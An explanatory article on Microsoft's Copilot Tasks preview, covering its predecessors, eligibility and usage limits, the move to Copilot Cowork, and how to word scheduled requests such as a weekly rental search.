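# Microsoft's Copilot Tasks preview: how it carries out work in the background

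## What Copilot Tasks is and what came before it

Copilot Tasks is an AI agent that Microsoft announced on 26 February 2026 for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant. The user describes a job in ordinary language, such as comparing quotes from plumbers or compiling a briefing every Monday. The software works through the job on a computer and web browser that Microsoft runs remotely, then reports back. Microsoft released it as a research preview, an early version for a small number of users whose feedback would shape the general launch, with a waitlist for everyone else. Microsoft has since told users with personal accounts that it will automatically move their tasks to Copilot Cowork, another of its products.

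In its launch post, *Copilot Tasks*, Microsoft called conversational chatbots the first chapter of AI and Copilot Tasks the beginning of the second. But the product's central mechanism is an AI operating a browser on a remote machine, which Microsoft had offered to paying subscribers since mid-2025. The February 2026 launch was therefore less new than that claim suggests.

### Agents, cloud browsers and background work

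A chatbot replies to a request, while an agent works towards a goal through a series of actions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner reservation gets a list of restaurants and still has to make the booking. An agent opens a reservation site, searches for the date, reads which times are free and fills in the form, choosing each step based on the result of the last. According to Microsoft's support page *Using Copilot Tasks*, the user works step by step in a chat, but with Tasks the user states a goal and Copilot plans the steps and carries them out.

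The line between chatbots and agents is blurry, since a chatbot that searches the web before answering already takes a step or two by itself. But an agent's mistakes tend to do more harm, because making a booking or emailing a landlord changes things outside the conversation, and a web search does not.

Copilot Tasks can act through a cloud browser or through connectors. The cloud browser is an ordinary web browser on the remote machine, which Copilot Tasks operates as a person would, by clicking, scrolling and typing. It can try to use any page that a human visitor can use, even if the website's owner has built nothing for AI systems. Some sites restrict automated visitors, and there it may fail or hand over to the user. A connector is a link that the user authorises between Copilot and a service such as email, a calendar or file storage. It lets Copilot draft a message or look up an appointment,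 presumably without clicking through the service's web pages. Microsoft pitched Copilot Tasks to people who are not programmers, promising that they would not have to configure "agents or MCPs". MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard that developers use to connect AI models to outside tools.

Copilot Tasks works "in the background" in two senses. The agent does not take over the user's screen or mouse during a task, because the browser it controls runs elsewhere. A user who has scheduled a task also does not need to be present when it starts. Judging from this design, it seems the user's own computer could be asleep the whole time. The user can still watch the steps as they happen in the Tasks view, the screen in Copilot that lists every task. Copilot also stops to ask for consent before actions such as spending money or sending a message, so a task may be left waiting for an answer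 while the user is away.

### Copilot Actions, 2025

Microsoft first promised something like Copilot Tasks on 4 April 2025, as part of its fiftieth-anniversary announcements. Its *Your AI Companion* introduced Copilot Actions, which would book event tickets, reserve a table or send a gift to a friend in response to a simple chat prompt. Microsoft named ten launch partners, including Booking.com, OpenTable and 1-800-Flowers.com, and said that Actions would also work with most other websites.

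Kulp (2025) noted in *Microsoft debuts more features for AI outside work* that the anniversary press materials never used the word "agent", even though Actions seemed to draw on the same ideas as the agents Microsoft was selling to businesses. The 2026 launch post for Tasks uses the word only to promise that nobody will have to configure an agent. Actions and Tasks are both agents by any ordinary definition, but Microsoft seems to have judged that consumers would rather hear about a to-do list.

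A working version of Actions surfaced in mid-May 2025. *Experimental Copilot Actions lets testers control a virtual browser*, published by TestingCatalog, a site that specialises in unreleased software features, described a split screen with a desktop-style window in the centre, the Copilot chat on the right, and a "Take Over" button that gave the user control of the remote mouse. TestingCatalog found Actions slow to start and to act, and likened it to Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI then offered to subscribers on its expensive ChatGPT Pro plan. On 4 June, according to Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2025), Actions became available to Copilot Pro subscribers in the United States through Copilot Labs, the company's showcase for experimental features.

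According to the Labs page *Copilot Actions*, Copilot opened its own copy of Microsoft's Edge browser inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server. It took a screenshot of the current page, used it to choose the next step, and carried out that step with the mouse or keyboard. When a site requested personal or payment details, Copilot asked the user to provide them or take control of the remote browser. Because this copy of Edge was separate from the user's own, it could not access passwords saved on the user's computer.

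Most of what the support page for Tasks describes resembles Actions: the clicking, scrolling and typing, the screenshots, and the handover to the user at sensitive moments. Microsoft does not state in the launch post or the support page whether Tasks reuses the technology behind Actions, but the resemblance makes it likely.

By October 2025, Microsoft had renamed the feature and opened it to more people. Microsoft's *Copilot Web Actions* describes the same cloud browser, now available to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers outside the European Economic Area. The browser appeared in the middle of the chat window beside a running list of steps, and users could later replay the whole task, pausing and rewinding it. Each of Microsoft's eleven sample prompts described a single errand on a named website, such as a bouquet from 1800Flowers.com or a cruise from Priceline.com, and the user started each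 errand by hand.

### Browse with Copilot, in the user's own browser

Microsoft also gave the name "Actions" to a feature that worked quite differently. The company widened access to Copilot Actions in Edge on 23 October 2025, according to Windows Central's *Copilot in Microsoft Edge can now analyse your browsing history* (2025). It later renamed the feature Browse with Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the actions run locally, in a tab of the browser the user already has open, rather than on a remote machine, and a cursor icon marks the tab where Copilot is working.

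The practical difference is mostly in what the agent can access from the start. Browse with Copilot can use the browser's cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, so if the user has signed in to a shop or a mailbox, Copilot is signed in as well. It can also read the other tabs open in that window, so it can summarise several pages at once or reformat a document the user is halfway through. Edge withholds saved passwords, autofill data and wallet information from it. Even so, the agent may be signed in to the user's accounts when it misreads an instruction or follows a malicious one hidden in a web page.

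A cloud browser starts without the sign-ins on the user's computer. This is safer but less convenient, because someone has to sign in before the agent can do anything that requires a login. Copilot Tasks reduces this inconvenience a little by letting users keep cookies in the cloud browser for up to 30 days. The cloud design also makes it easier to leave a task running while the user is away, since an agent running in a browser tab on a laptop presumably stops when the laptop does.

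### What Tasks added

The most obvious addition in Copilot Tasks is scheduling. A Web Action began when the user submitted a prompt and ended with a notice that the action was closed. Tasks still works this way for what Microsoft calls regular tasks, which start at once and run once, but it adds scheduled tasks, which run at a set time or repeat. Microsoft gives the example of a weekly email about how its own stock is performing.

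Tasks can also produce and edit files. The result might be a study plan or a slide deck, rather than the booking or order that Actions produced. In the launch examples, Tasks builds the deck from material in the user's mailbox.

That depends on connectors, which are less new than they may seem. Actions could apparently handle email and calendars already, since Microsoft listed sending an email and deleting a calendar event among the steps for which it would ask for supervision. Presumably it used the web versions of those services after the user had signed in. A connector replaces the sign-in with a standing authorisation, and Microsoft states that Copilot may use a connected service on a recurring or ongoing basis if the user tells it to. Without something like this, scheduling would be much less useful, because a user who wanted the inbox sorted every evening would have to log in every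 evening to let the task start.

Standing access also made at least one early commentator hesitate. In *This new Microsoft Copilot feature might actually make it good*, Corden liked the idea of scheduling laborious chores such as collecting links or finding timestamps in a podcast, but was not sure about trusting Tasks with email.

Microsoft did not mention Actions in the launch post, so reporters had to work out how it related to Tasks. Windows Central's *Copilot just launched a to‑do list that completes itself* called the difference unclear, but guessed that Tasks did more in the background, while Actions happened in front of the user.

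The guess is only partly right. "Behind the scenes" was Microsoft's own phrase for Actions in April 2025, and users can watch a task run in Tasks much as they could watch a Web Action. The description fits Browse with Copilot much better, and Windows Central may have had that product in mind, since it had been called Actions only months before. A prompt for reader comments on the same page added to the confusion by describing Tasks as a tool that gathers action items from emails and meetings into an organised list. Tasks is meant to carry out the items, and drawing up the list is at most a by-product, though Microsoft's slogan, "a to-do list that does itself", is easy to misread that way.

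### The Researcher and Analyst modes

On 16 February 2026, ten days before the announcement, TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Researcher and Analyst agents in Copilot Tasks* (2026) described the feature from unreleased builds of Copilot. The feature was in a drop-down menu and had two entry points. "New Task" took a free-form request, and "Scheduled Task" ran a prompt once, daily, weekly or monthly. A selector offered three modes, Auto, Researcher and Analyst.

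Two of those names, Researcher and Analyst, already belonged to business products. Microsoft (2025) had introduced them in March 2025 as reasoning agents for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of the assistant. According to TestingCatalog, the workplace Researcher used OpenAI's deep research model to investigate questions across the web and a company's own data, and Analyst used o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, to analyse data by writing and running Python code. TestingCatalog thought Auto was a general-purpose agent that combined the browser control of Copilot Actions with deep research. It tried some of the functions and found the slides and web-based reports notably good.

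Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Testing Copilot Tasks With Built-in Researcher and Analyst Agents* repeated these findings but relied on TestingCatalog, so it is not independent confirmation. All of this describes software that Microsoft had not released and could still change.

The two entry points did ship, and they match the regular and scheduled tasks on Microsoft's support page. Neither the launch post nor the support page mentions a mode selector, or Auto, Researcher or Analyst as options within Tasks. Microsoft may have dropped the selector, kept the general-purpose agent and removed the choice, or left the control out of its documentation. On the available evidence, users should not expect those modes in the preview. There is also no good reason to assume that Tasks ran on the OpenAI models TestingCatalog named, because TestingCatalog was describing the workplace agents.

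### Rivals in early 2026

Thurrott's *Microsoft Brings Agentic AI to its Consumer Chatbot With New Copilot Tasks* pointed out that other consumer assistants could already act on a user's behalf: ChatGPT had an agent mode on its paid plans, and Google had recently added "Auto browse" to Chrome for some US subscribers. Anthropic had introduced Claude Cowork in January, which plans and completes jobs using the files on a Windows or Mac computer, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's new Copilot Cowork moves beyond chat to execute real-world tasks*. Windows Report's *Microsoft Introduces Copilot Tasks to Turn AI Into an Autonomous Digital Worker* also listed Perplexity Computer and two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, as competitors.

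## Getting access: eligibility, usage limits and status by December 2026

Anyone looking for Copilot Tasks in December 2026 will probably end up with Copilot Cowork instead, because Microsoft has announced an automatic move from Tasks to Cowork. Cowork is an agent that Microsoft first offered to workplaces and had extended to personal accounts by August 2026. Its published requirements are stricter than any Microsoft published for Tasks. Users need a Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro subscription in the United States or Canada, and at least some of the people who used Tasks during the preview had neither plan.

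### The waitlist and the preview

When the preview opened on 26 February 2026, Microsoft promised to add people from the waitlist over the "coming weeks", notify them when their turn came, and eventually launch broadly. It did not say when the broad launch would happen, how many people would be in the first group or how it would choose between applicants.

By May, the preview had widened, and ordinary subscribers were posting on Microsoft's support forum about tasks they had run. Microsoft still describes Tasks on its support page as "currently available in preview", and it doesn't seem to have announced a general release before it shifted its focus to Cowork.

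### Countries, accounts and subscriptions

Neither the launch post nor the support page names a country. The only lead comes from the support forum, where Ali (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Tasks Preview limit*, asked why Tasks had stopped working. The forum's AI system replied with what it presented as a quotation from Microsoft, saying that Tasks was available in preview "in the US".

The quotation nearly matches a note on the Tasks support page, but the note doesn't include the words "in the US". The AI system may have drawn on an older version of another Microsoft page, since the current usage page has a similar footnote restricting Cowork to two countries. It may also have misquoted its source. A US-only preview is plausible, but no official page confirms it.

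*From AI Answers to AI Action*, by the New Zealand IT company Kinetics, encouraged readers to join the waitlist and suggested a weekly check of listings on Trade Me, a local auction site, as a task. It doesn't show whether anyone in New Zealand got access.

People could sign in to the consumer Copilot with a personal Microsoft account or through Google or Apple. On the Tasks support page, in its answer about AI training, Microsoft addresses people who sign in with "a Microsoft Account or other third-party authentication", so it seems both groups could run tasks.

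The evidence on subscriptions conflicts. Ali had a Microsoft 365 Personal plan and used Tasks for about a week before reaching a limit. Cen also had a Personal plan (*Surface pro 11 using Copilot Task reach weekly limit and never refresh*, 2026). A forum moderator told Cen that Tasks belonged to the more expensive Premium plan, and that Cen had most likely reached the cap for free users. Even if the moderator was right, people without Premium could evidently run some tasks, and Premium gave them a higher limit. The moderator was external staff without access to Microsoft's account systems, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from the product team.

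Kinetics claimed that Tasks requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, the per-user add-on that organisations buy on top of plans such as Business Standard or E3. This looks wrong. Microsoft launched Tasks in its consumer assistant and described it as "designed for everyone, not just developers or enterprises", and neither the launch post nor the support page lists a business licence as a requirement. Ali and Cen had household subscriptions. In a later comparison of Tasks with Cowork, Kinetics listed the requirement only for Cowork, which did need the licence at the time.

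### Usage limits by plan

Microsoft's current pages give no number for how many tasks anyone could run. On its usage page for individual subscribers, updated in October 2026, Microsoft has no entry for Tasks at all. It does list Cowork, along with Researcher and Analyst, the two research tools whose names turned up in unreleased builds of Tasks:

| Microsoft 365 plan | Cowork (preview) | Researcher and Analyst |
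|---|---|---|
| Personal | Not available | Not available |
| Family | Not available | Not available |
| Premium | Limited usage | Extensive usage |
| Pro | Highest usage | Extensive usage |

Microsoft doesn't define "limited" or "highest", and it warns that limits may vary with the feature, where in the product someone uses it, and system conditions. Only a subscription's owner gets the AI features, so a relative who shares the plan can't use Cowork through it. Premium costs $19.99 a month in the United States, according to Microsoft, and Office Watch lists the Canadian price as C$27.

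Two more precise figures have circulated, but neither is reliable for Copilot Tasks. The forum's AI system gave Cen these as the Copilot Tasks limits for Premium subscribers: 25 tasks a month for "Agents" and 10 a month for "Actions". The first figure comes from a table of Premium limits that Office Watch reproduced. In that table, the 25 tasks are shared between Researcher and Analyst, and a "task" is Microsoft's unit for counting their use. The second figure is most likely the limit for Copilot Actions.

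Both figures also fit Tasks badly. They are monthly, while the people who ran out of Tasks described a weekly limit. Microsoft's own first example was a job that sorts the user's email every evening. If each evening counted separately, a cap of 10 a month would have stopped that job after the tenth evening.

### What a recurring task would use up

If each run of a scheduled task uses one unit of the allowance, a daily task uses 7 units a week and 28 to 31 a month. A weekly task uses 1 unit a week and 4 or 5 a month. Someone with one of each would use 8 units a week, or 32 to 36 a month, before requesting any other tasks.

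The launch examples are more demanding than that. A user who wanted the evening email job, the Monday briefing and the Friday search for rental flats would use 9 runs a week. Microsoft also suggested having Tasks watch used-car listings "24/7". Hourly checks would use 168 runs a week, though Microsoft didn't say how often the agent would check.

Microsoft has not confirmed that each run of a scheduled task counts toward the usage limit. Its usage page defines feature limits in general as the number of times a subscriber can use a feature within a set period. This suggests that each run would count, but setting up a schedule might equally count as a single use. Microsoft could also weight runs by how much computing they need, in which case a long search through plumbers' websites would use more of the limit than a short email summary.

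Cowork subscribers may be able to see how a scheduled run affects their limits by checking them before and after the run. Microsoft lets people do this under "Services & subscriptions" in their Microsoft account. It would be sensible to try this with a weekly task before setting up a daily one.

### The limits that did not reset, May 2026

Between 17 and 28 May 2026, four people complained on Microsoft's support forum that they had reached a limit and then stayed locked out.

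- Halley (2026), in *Co-Pilot Task Limit*, had a Premium plan and received a message on 11 May to try again on Friday. Friday came and went, Microsoft's support staff advised waiting another 24 hours, and the message was still there on Sunday.
- Ali waited a week for the weekly limit to reset, then a second week, and still couldn't open Tasks from any device. The rest of Copilot worked normally.
- Cen had bought a Personal plan expecting a larger allowance, and reported that the weekly limit never refreshed.
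- Klotzek (2026), in *You’ve reached your weekly Tasks limit*, had seen the message almost two weeks earlier and did not name a plan.

Four posts can't show how common the problem was, since people whose limits reset on time had no reason to write. But if we count back from their posts, Halley, Ali and Klotzek all seem to have hit their limits within about a week of each other, in the first half of May. A fault in the reset around that time would explain this, or a change in how Microsoft measured usage, if the old message about a weekly limit stayed in place afterwards.

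The moderator told Cen that a Personal plan didn't include Tasks, but that doesn't explain the case of Halley, who was paying for Premium. A different moderator told Ali, correctly but without explaining much, that limits and reset times could behave unexpectedly during a preview.

The automated replies were even less useful. The one Klotzek received was about quotas for Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. This is another reason to be wary of the US-only quotation, which came from the same system. None of the four threads contains an official diagnosis or a report that access was restored.

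### The app merger of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, Microsoft began merging the consumer Copilot app, where Tasks had appeared, with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which people used mainly for work but could also open with a personal account. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* reported that the change would reach phones and the web in mid-August, and Windows and Mac computers in mid-September. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout*, the desktop version would be optional at first.

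Microsoft retired Group Chat, Podcasts, Deep Research and Copilot Labs. In *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, the company said it expected future experiments to appear in other programmes, such as Frontier, its early-access scheme. It also said that Mico, an animated character that reacted to users during voice conversations, was moving to a tutoring feature.

Tasks is missing from these notices. This could mean that Tasks carried on as before, or that Microsoft didn't think a limited preview needed a formal retirement. The omission is more noticeable because Microsoft gave Deep Research its own page, *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app*, with a closing date and a named alternative, Researcher, for Premium subscribers.

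In its general guide to the merger, Microsoft told users that their chats, images and other Copilot content would move with them, but did not mention schedules or connectors. It also warned that some features might be temporarily unavailable during the rollout, and advised anyone who wanted to "tackle complex multi-step tasks" to buy a Microsoft 365 subscription. Since Tasks did this kind of work, the advice suggests that Microsoft had decided to put such work behind a paid plan.

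Microsoft's *MC1325422* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced a new "Tasks tab" in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, due between May and July. Despite the similar name, the tab is probably not a sign that the consumer preview survived. The notice is about simpler navigation in the workplace app, and Microsoft did not connect the tab with the preview.

### Cowork and Autopilot

Cowork and Autopilot both began as products for organisations. Cowork works mainly inside Microsoft 365, where it sends email, arranges meetings, posts in Teams and creates documents. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) set the terms in June. Organisations need a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence for each user and also pay charges that depend on the tasks those users run. Microsoft describes Autopilot as an always-on agent with its own identity, memory and tools, which operates inside an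 organisation's private area of Microsoft's cloud. It began reaching Frontier customers on 17 November, according to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026). Microsoft had introduced Tasks in February with the words "It's not autopilot. It's a copilot", and the Autopilot product has no direct connection with it.

Tasks and Cowork became harder to tell apart once Microsoft opened Cowork to personal accounts. In the spring the difference was clear, and Kinetics summed up Tasks as personal errands on the open web and Cowork as a colleague inside a company's own systems.

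### From Tasks to Cowork

The personal version of Cowork does most of what Tasks did. According to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, it can operate websites, create and edit files, handle email and calendars, and run jobs on a schedule. Long passages of the page, including the list of actions that need the user's approval, repeat the Tasks support page almost word for word. Microsoft doesn't mention Tasks there, but the shared text supports its message to personal users that their tasks are moving to Cowork. Cowork is an existing product with its own history, its own interface and different access requirements, so Microsoft is replacing Tasks rather than renaming it.

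Subscribers sign in to Copilot with a personal Microsoft account and select Cowork in the switch next to Chat. Cowork runs in a web browser and in the Copilot desktop app. As of September, the work version was generally available and the personal version was still a preview, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026).

The announced move could leave some Tasks users without access to Cowork. Ali and Cen ran tasks on Personal plans, which don't include it. Anyone who got into the Tasks preview from outside the United States and Canada would have the same problem. People who signed in to Copilot through Google or Apple might too, since Cowork requires a Microsoft account with an eligible subscription. Microsoft's public pages don't explain what happens to these people's tasks. These users may have to upgrade, or Microsoft may make an exception.

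It is also unclear how much of a task's setup will carry over. On the Tasks support page, Microsoft listed saved sign-in cookies and memories of preferences and dates from earlier tasks among the information it stores, but its equivalent list for Cowork includes neither. If Cowork doesn't keep sign-in cookies, a recurring task that needs them might stop and wait for the user to log in again. Anyone who relies on a scheduled task may want to copy its instructions and timing before the move and watch the first run afterwards.

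## Choosing a task and describing it

Microsoft offers one-off tasks, such as ordering pizza for the family tonight, and scheduled tasks, which can run once or repeat. Recurring tasks are therefore a kind of scheduled task, although Microsoft's launch post lists the two separately ("recurring, scheduled, or run once").

The wording of a request matters more when the task is scheduled. Someone who has just asked Copilot to order a pizza is probably still around to answer a question about toppings. When a task starts at eight on a Friday morning, the user may not be available, so the instructions have to cover whatever is likely to come up.

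### The twelve announced examples

Microsoft launched Tasks with twelve sample jobs. It gave timings for only some of them and mostly didn't say what the agent would need to read, so the missing details in the table are inferred.

| Job | When it runs | What it must read | What it produces | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort email | Every evening | Mailbox | Urgent emails with draft replies | Unsubscribes from promotional mail |
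| Find rentals | Every Friday | Listing sites | New listings | Books showings |
| Weekly briefing | Monday mornings | Calendar, travel plans, user's priorities | Briefing and analysis of time use | Nothing |
| Study plan | Once | Syllabus, calendar | Plan and practice tests | Blocks time in the calendar |
| Slide deck | Once | Emails, attachments, images | Slides with charts and talking points | Nothing |
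| Job search | Once or repeatedly | Job sites, CV | Matching jobs, tailored CVs and cover letters | Nothing |
| Birthday party | Once, over several days | Venue sites, guest list, replies | Party plan and list of replies | Books a venue, sends invitations |
| Plumber | Once | Reviews, quotes | Comparison of quotes | Books a plumber |
| Used car | "24/7" | Car listings | Suitable cars | Contacts dealers, books a test drive |
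| Airport ride | Around a flight | Flight status, ride service | Reservation | Reserves a ride and adjusts it |
| Hotel | When the price drops | Current booking, hotel rates | Cheaper booking | Rebooks the room |
| Subscriptions | Once | Emails or account pages | List with unused ones flagged | Cancels subscriptions |

Nine of the twelve change something besides the report or file the user gets back. The job search isn't one of them, because Microsoft offered to tailor the applications but not to send them. Some of the changes are much harder to undo than others. A student can delete a study session from a calendar in seconds, but someone who loses a subscription at an old price may never get that price again.

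In its Transparency Note for personal accounts, Microsoft (2026) advises caution with agents whose actions could have significant consequences, be irreversible or share sensitive information. The Monday briefing is only partly safe by that standard. It changes nothing, but it needs access to the user's calendar and probably their email. A rental search that stops before booking anything is a better first task because it needs only public websites.

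The agent can stop early on most of the other jobs too. It can compare plumbers and leave the phone call to the user, or list unused subscriptions without cancelling them. This is less convenient, but the user often keeps most of the time savings, since searching and comparing tend to take longer than the final step.

### Tasks that wait for an event

Three of the examples depend on something happening at an unknown time: a suitable car comes up for sale, a flight runs late, or a hotel room gets cheaper. Microsoft does not explain how often the agent checks for these events. Its support page describes only three ways to start a task, which are submitting it, setting a time and setting a recurring schedule.

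Pureinfotech's *Copilot Tasks pushes Microsoft's AI beyond chat and into real work* reported that a task could "stay active until a defined condition is met". Microsoft's launch post does not describe such a mode, so the claim may be Pureinfotech's reading of the hotel and car examples. The agent might keep a single task open for weeks or start a new run at intervals.

How useful the task is depends on how often the agent checks. Suppose a hotel cuts its price for six hours, starting at a random time, and the agent checks once every 24 hours. It has a 6/24, or 25%, chance of catching the sale. Hourly checks would catch it every time. A daily check is probably fine for a used car that stays on the market for two weeks, but almost useless for a flight delay announced two hours before landing.

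The most frequent schedule TestingCatalog found in the unreleased builds was daily. Microsoft hasn't published the intervals available in the preview. If daily was still the shortest interval, the airport ride would have needed some mechanism other than the ordinary schedule.

Microsoft later added event triggers to the workplace version of Cowork, according to ilyagrebnov's *(Co)work in Progress* (2026), a log of new features by a Microsoft employee. For example, a task can start when a particular person sends an email or when someone mentions the user in a Teams channel. The triggers cover Teams, Outlook email and meetings, but not prices or flight times on websites. An airline's email about a delay might start a task, though. Microsoft's guide to Cowork for personal accounts describes only set times and recurring schedules.

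Someone waiting for a price drop should state how often to check, such as "every day at 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.", instead of asking the agent to "keep an eye on" the price. Cowork shows the user the schedule and asks for approval before activating it, so the user can catch a request for "24/7" monitoring that has been scheduled as a once-a-day check. For anything urgent, an alert from the airline or hotel is safer.

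The hotel example also needs a definition of "drops". A rate that is $3 lower might be non-refundable or for a smaller room. Cancelling the original booking might also cost more than the saving. A better instruction would set a minimum saving after fees and require the same dates, room type and cancellation terms.

### Work that does not suit Tasks

Microsoft warns that Tasks may not work well on websites that restrict automated visitors. This is a bigger problem for scheduled tasks, because the user may not be available to take over when one runs. Trying the site in a one-off task first can help users decide whether to schedule a task there.

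Microsoft also lists advanced document layout and design among the weak points of Copilot Tasks. It doesn't say what counts as "advanced", but Copilot Tasks can presumably make ordinary slides, since Microsoft promised a "polished slide deck" in the launch post. A brochure that has to match a printer's template exactly would be a poor choice of task.

Microsoft gives the same warning about highly sensitive or critical activities, and tells users not to rely on Copilot for professional advice or judgement, including financial, legal and medical advice. This often means splitting a job in two. For example, Tasks could collect the published prices of four home insurance policies, but the user or a broker should work out which policy covers enough.

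Microsoft also rules out using Tasks for sensitive decisions that affect people, such as decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, housing or safety. This probably still allows two of Microsoft's own examples, the job search and the rental search. It seems that people can use Tasks to find apartments or tailor a CV, but that landlords should not use it to choose between tenants, or employers to reject applicants.

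The Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for the company's consumer products, has a related but looser rule. *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes the version of 30 September 2026. Users may not have the AI make decisions or take actions "without appropriate human oversight" if these could seriously affect anyone's legal or financial position, life opportunities, employment or human rights. The Agreement therefore does not rule out such work under supervision, while the support page advises against using Tasks for these decisions at all. Neither is very precise, and a cautious user would follow the support page.

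Some of Microsoft's advice is hard to reconcile with its examples. Microsoft tells users not to give Tasks access to confidential or sensitive personal data that they wouldn't want it to use, including anything that might reveal their religion, sexual orientation or health. Most people's mailboxes contain a message from a doctor or a receipt for a donation, so anyone who takes the advice literally may have to avoid the email examples.

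### Terms of use and responsibility

Microsoft states on its support page that users are responsible for what Copilot Tasks does on their behalf. The Copilot Terms of Use in force at the launch were blunter, making users "solely responsible" for any actions they asked Copilot to take and for the consequences (Microsoft, 2025). The terms were older than Tasks, but they defined "Actions" as automated tasks that Copilot performs at the user's request, which seems broad enough to include it.

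The same terms have several practical effects:

- For anything the user buys through Copilot, the seller's prices, fees and refund rules apply, and the user is responsible for reading them. Microsoft takes no part in a dispute with the seller.
- Users agree to cover Microsoft's losses and legal costs if their use of Copilot leads to a claim against the company.
- Copilot is for personal use only. This is slightly awkward for a product that Microsoft advertised with a briefing on "key meetings", and the terms don't explain where personal use ends.

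Users who lose money also have little prospect of recovering it from Microsoft under the contract. According to the wording in ConductAtlas, the Agreement limits damages to one month's fee for the service, or $10 if the service is free. If a Premium subscription counts as the service, the limit for a subscriber in the United States would be about $20, and a single non-refundable hotel night could easily cost more.

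The Terms of Use also described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". That description doesn't suit software that books plumbers, and ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes* reported that the company intended to change it. Other AI developers also publish disclaimers, as ITPro pointed out, but theirs warn of errors and don't call the products entertainment. In its summary of the September update to the Services Agreement, Microsoft (2026) noted that it had clarified which versions of Copilot the Agreement covers. It is worth reading the current terms before letting an agent spend money.

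Microsoft's list of prohibited uses for Tasks includes fraud, harassment, malware and breaking into accounts. Users also may not use Tasks to avoid responsibility for a decision or to authorise something they would not be allowed to do themselves.

Users could break two of the rules with ordinary tasks. They must not share other people's personal information without authorisation, which could matter to a parent who uploads a guest list with addresses for a birthday party. They also must not violate the rules of another service, so a user who sends Tasks to a listing site that bans automated visitors may be breaking Microsoft's rules as well as the site's.

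### A rental search, from vague to specific

Microsoft's guide to Cowork warns that the agent may misinterpret ambiguous or overly broad instructions, and recommends clear, specific requests. Users can include the timing in the message that describes the job.

The Friday rental search shows what "specific" involves. All the wording and figures below are illustrative. A user might begin with this:

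> Every Friday, find new apartments near me and book showings.

This is close to Microsoft's own example, and almost every part of it is open to misreading.

"Near me" is a problem because the browser runs on a remote machine. Many websites guess a visitor's location from the internet connection, so a listing site might show results for the city where Microsoft's server is. Even if the site picks the right city, "near" could mean a ten-minute walk or a half-hour drive. Naming two neighbourhoods, such as Logan Square and Avondale in Chicago, prevents both mistakes.

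The request also needs a limit on the total monthly price, including compulsory fees. Without a limit, the agent will have to guess the budget or report everything. If the limit is $1,900 and covers only the advertised rent, the agent could include an apartment listed at $1,850 that costs $1,945 with $95 in monthly fees. The agent should keep and label listings that don't mention fees, since otherwise it might drop a good apartment or assume that the fees are zero.

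If the user doesn't name any sources, the agent may choose whichever sites come up first in a search, including ones that copy old adverts. It may also choose different sites each week, which would make old apartments look new. Naming two sites avoids this. The user should also ask the agent to report any site that failed to load, because otherwise an empty report could mean either that there were no apartments or that the agent couldn't open the sites.

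"New" is probably the most ambiguous word in the request. It could mean new since the last report, but Microsoft doesn't promise that one run can consult the results of the one before, so a date range is safer. "In the last seven days" might miss an apartment listed last Friday afternoon, after the morning run, if the site shows only dates and the agent counts back to Saturday. Asking for eight days creates a small overlap that covers this gap, though it may occasionally repeat a listing. Some sites also change the date whenever a landlord edits the advert, so the request should specify the date the listing first appeared.

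A sentence or two describing the report's format is also useful, because the agent might otherwise write three paragraphs recommending one apartment. A table with fixed columns lets the user compare apartments quickly, and a link in each row lets them check the details. Asking for "not stated" where information is missing makes the agent less likely to guess.

The instruction "book showings" doesn't specify which apartments to book, how many, or when the user is free. Taken literally, it could lead the agent to book nine appointments on one Saturday and give the user's phone number to nine strangers. Copilot is supposed to ask before it contacts people or submits personal details, but for a recurring task it may ask only once, during setup. The simplest solution is for the user to forbid booking until they have seen a few reports.

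With an hour and an end date added, the request might read:

> Every Friday at 8 a.m. Chicago time, until June 30, look for one-bedroom apartments to rent in Logan Square or Avondale, Chicago. The total cost must be $1,900 a month or less, including compulsory fees. If a listing doesn't give the fees, keep it and write "fees not stated". Use only Site A and Site B, and tell me if either didn't load. Include only listings that first appeared in the last eight days, and ignore dates that only show an update. Give me one table, cheapest first, with the address, monthly cost, date listed, move-in date and a link. List each apartment once, and write "not stated" for missing details. If there is nothing new, tell me. Do not contact anyone, fill in contact forms or book showings.

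The end date stops the search from running and using up the user's allowance long after they have moved. Before scheduling the request, it would be sensible to run it as a one-off task and compare the table with what the two sites show.

A user who later wants help with viewings could add a limit, such as no more than two on Saturday between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. But submitting the booking as a separate one-off task after reading the report may work better. Microsoft cautions that Cowork may not complete complex jobs with many dependencies, and a booking depends on the user's calendar and the landlord's form and reply. If the separate booking fails, the user still has the list of apartments.

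## How a task runs on the cloud computer and browser

Microsoft says Copilot may post progress updates or partial results while it works on a task, and may pause to ask for information or approval. At the end, it delivers a result for the user to review.

Microsoft has published little beyond this outline. It describes the browser work most fully in its documentation for Copilot Actions, the 2025 predecessor to Tasks, so any detailed explanation of Tasks has to rely partly on that documentation.

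### From request to report

It isn't clear whether users see the plan before Copilot acts on it. Windows Report wrote that Copilot "presents its plan for review". In the launch post, Microsoft wrote only that Copilot "plans and goes to work" and that the user can adjust things as needed. That wording doesn't guarantee a pause before the first step. Users could ask for the plan in their request ("list your steps and wait for my reply"), but Copilot might not wait.

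Copilot can use connectors to access email, calendars, contacts and files, but Microsoft lists them only for its own OneDrive and Outlook.com and for Google's Drive, Gmail, Calendar and Contacts. Copilot would presumably have to use the cloud browser to access a Yahoo mailbox or a Dropbox folder.

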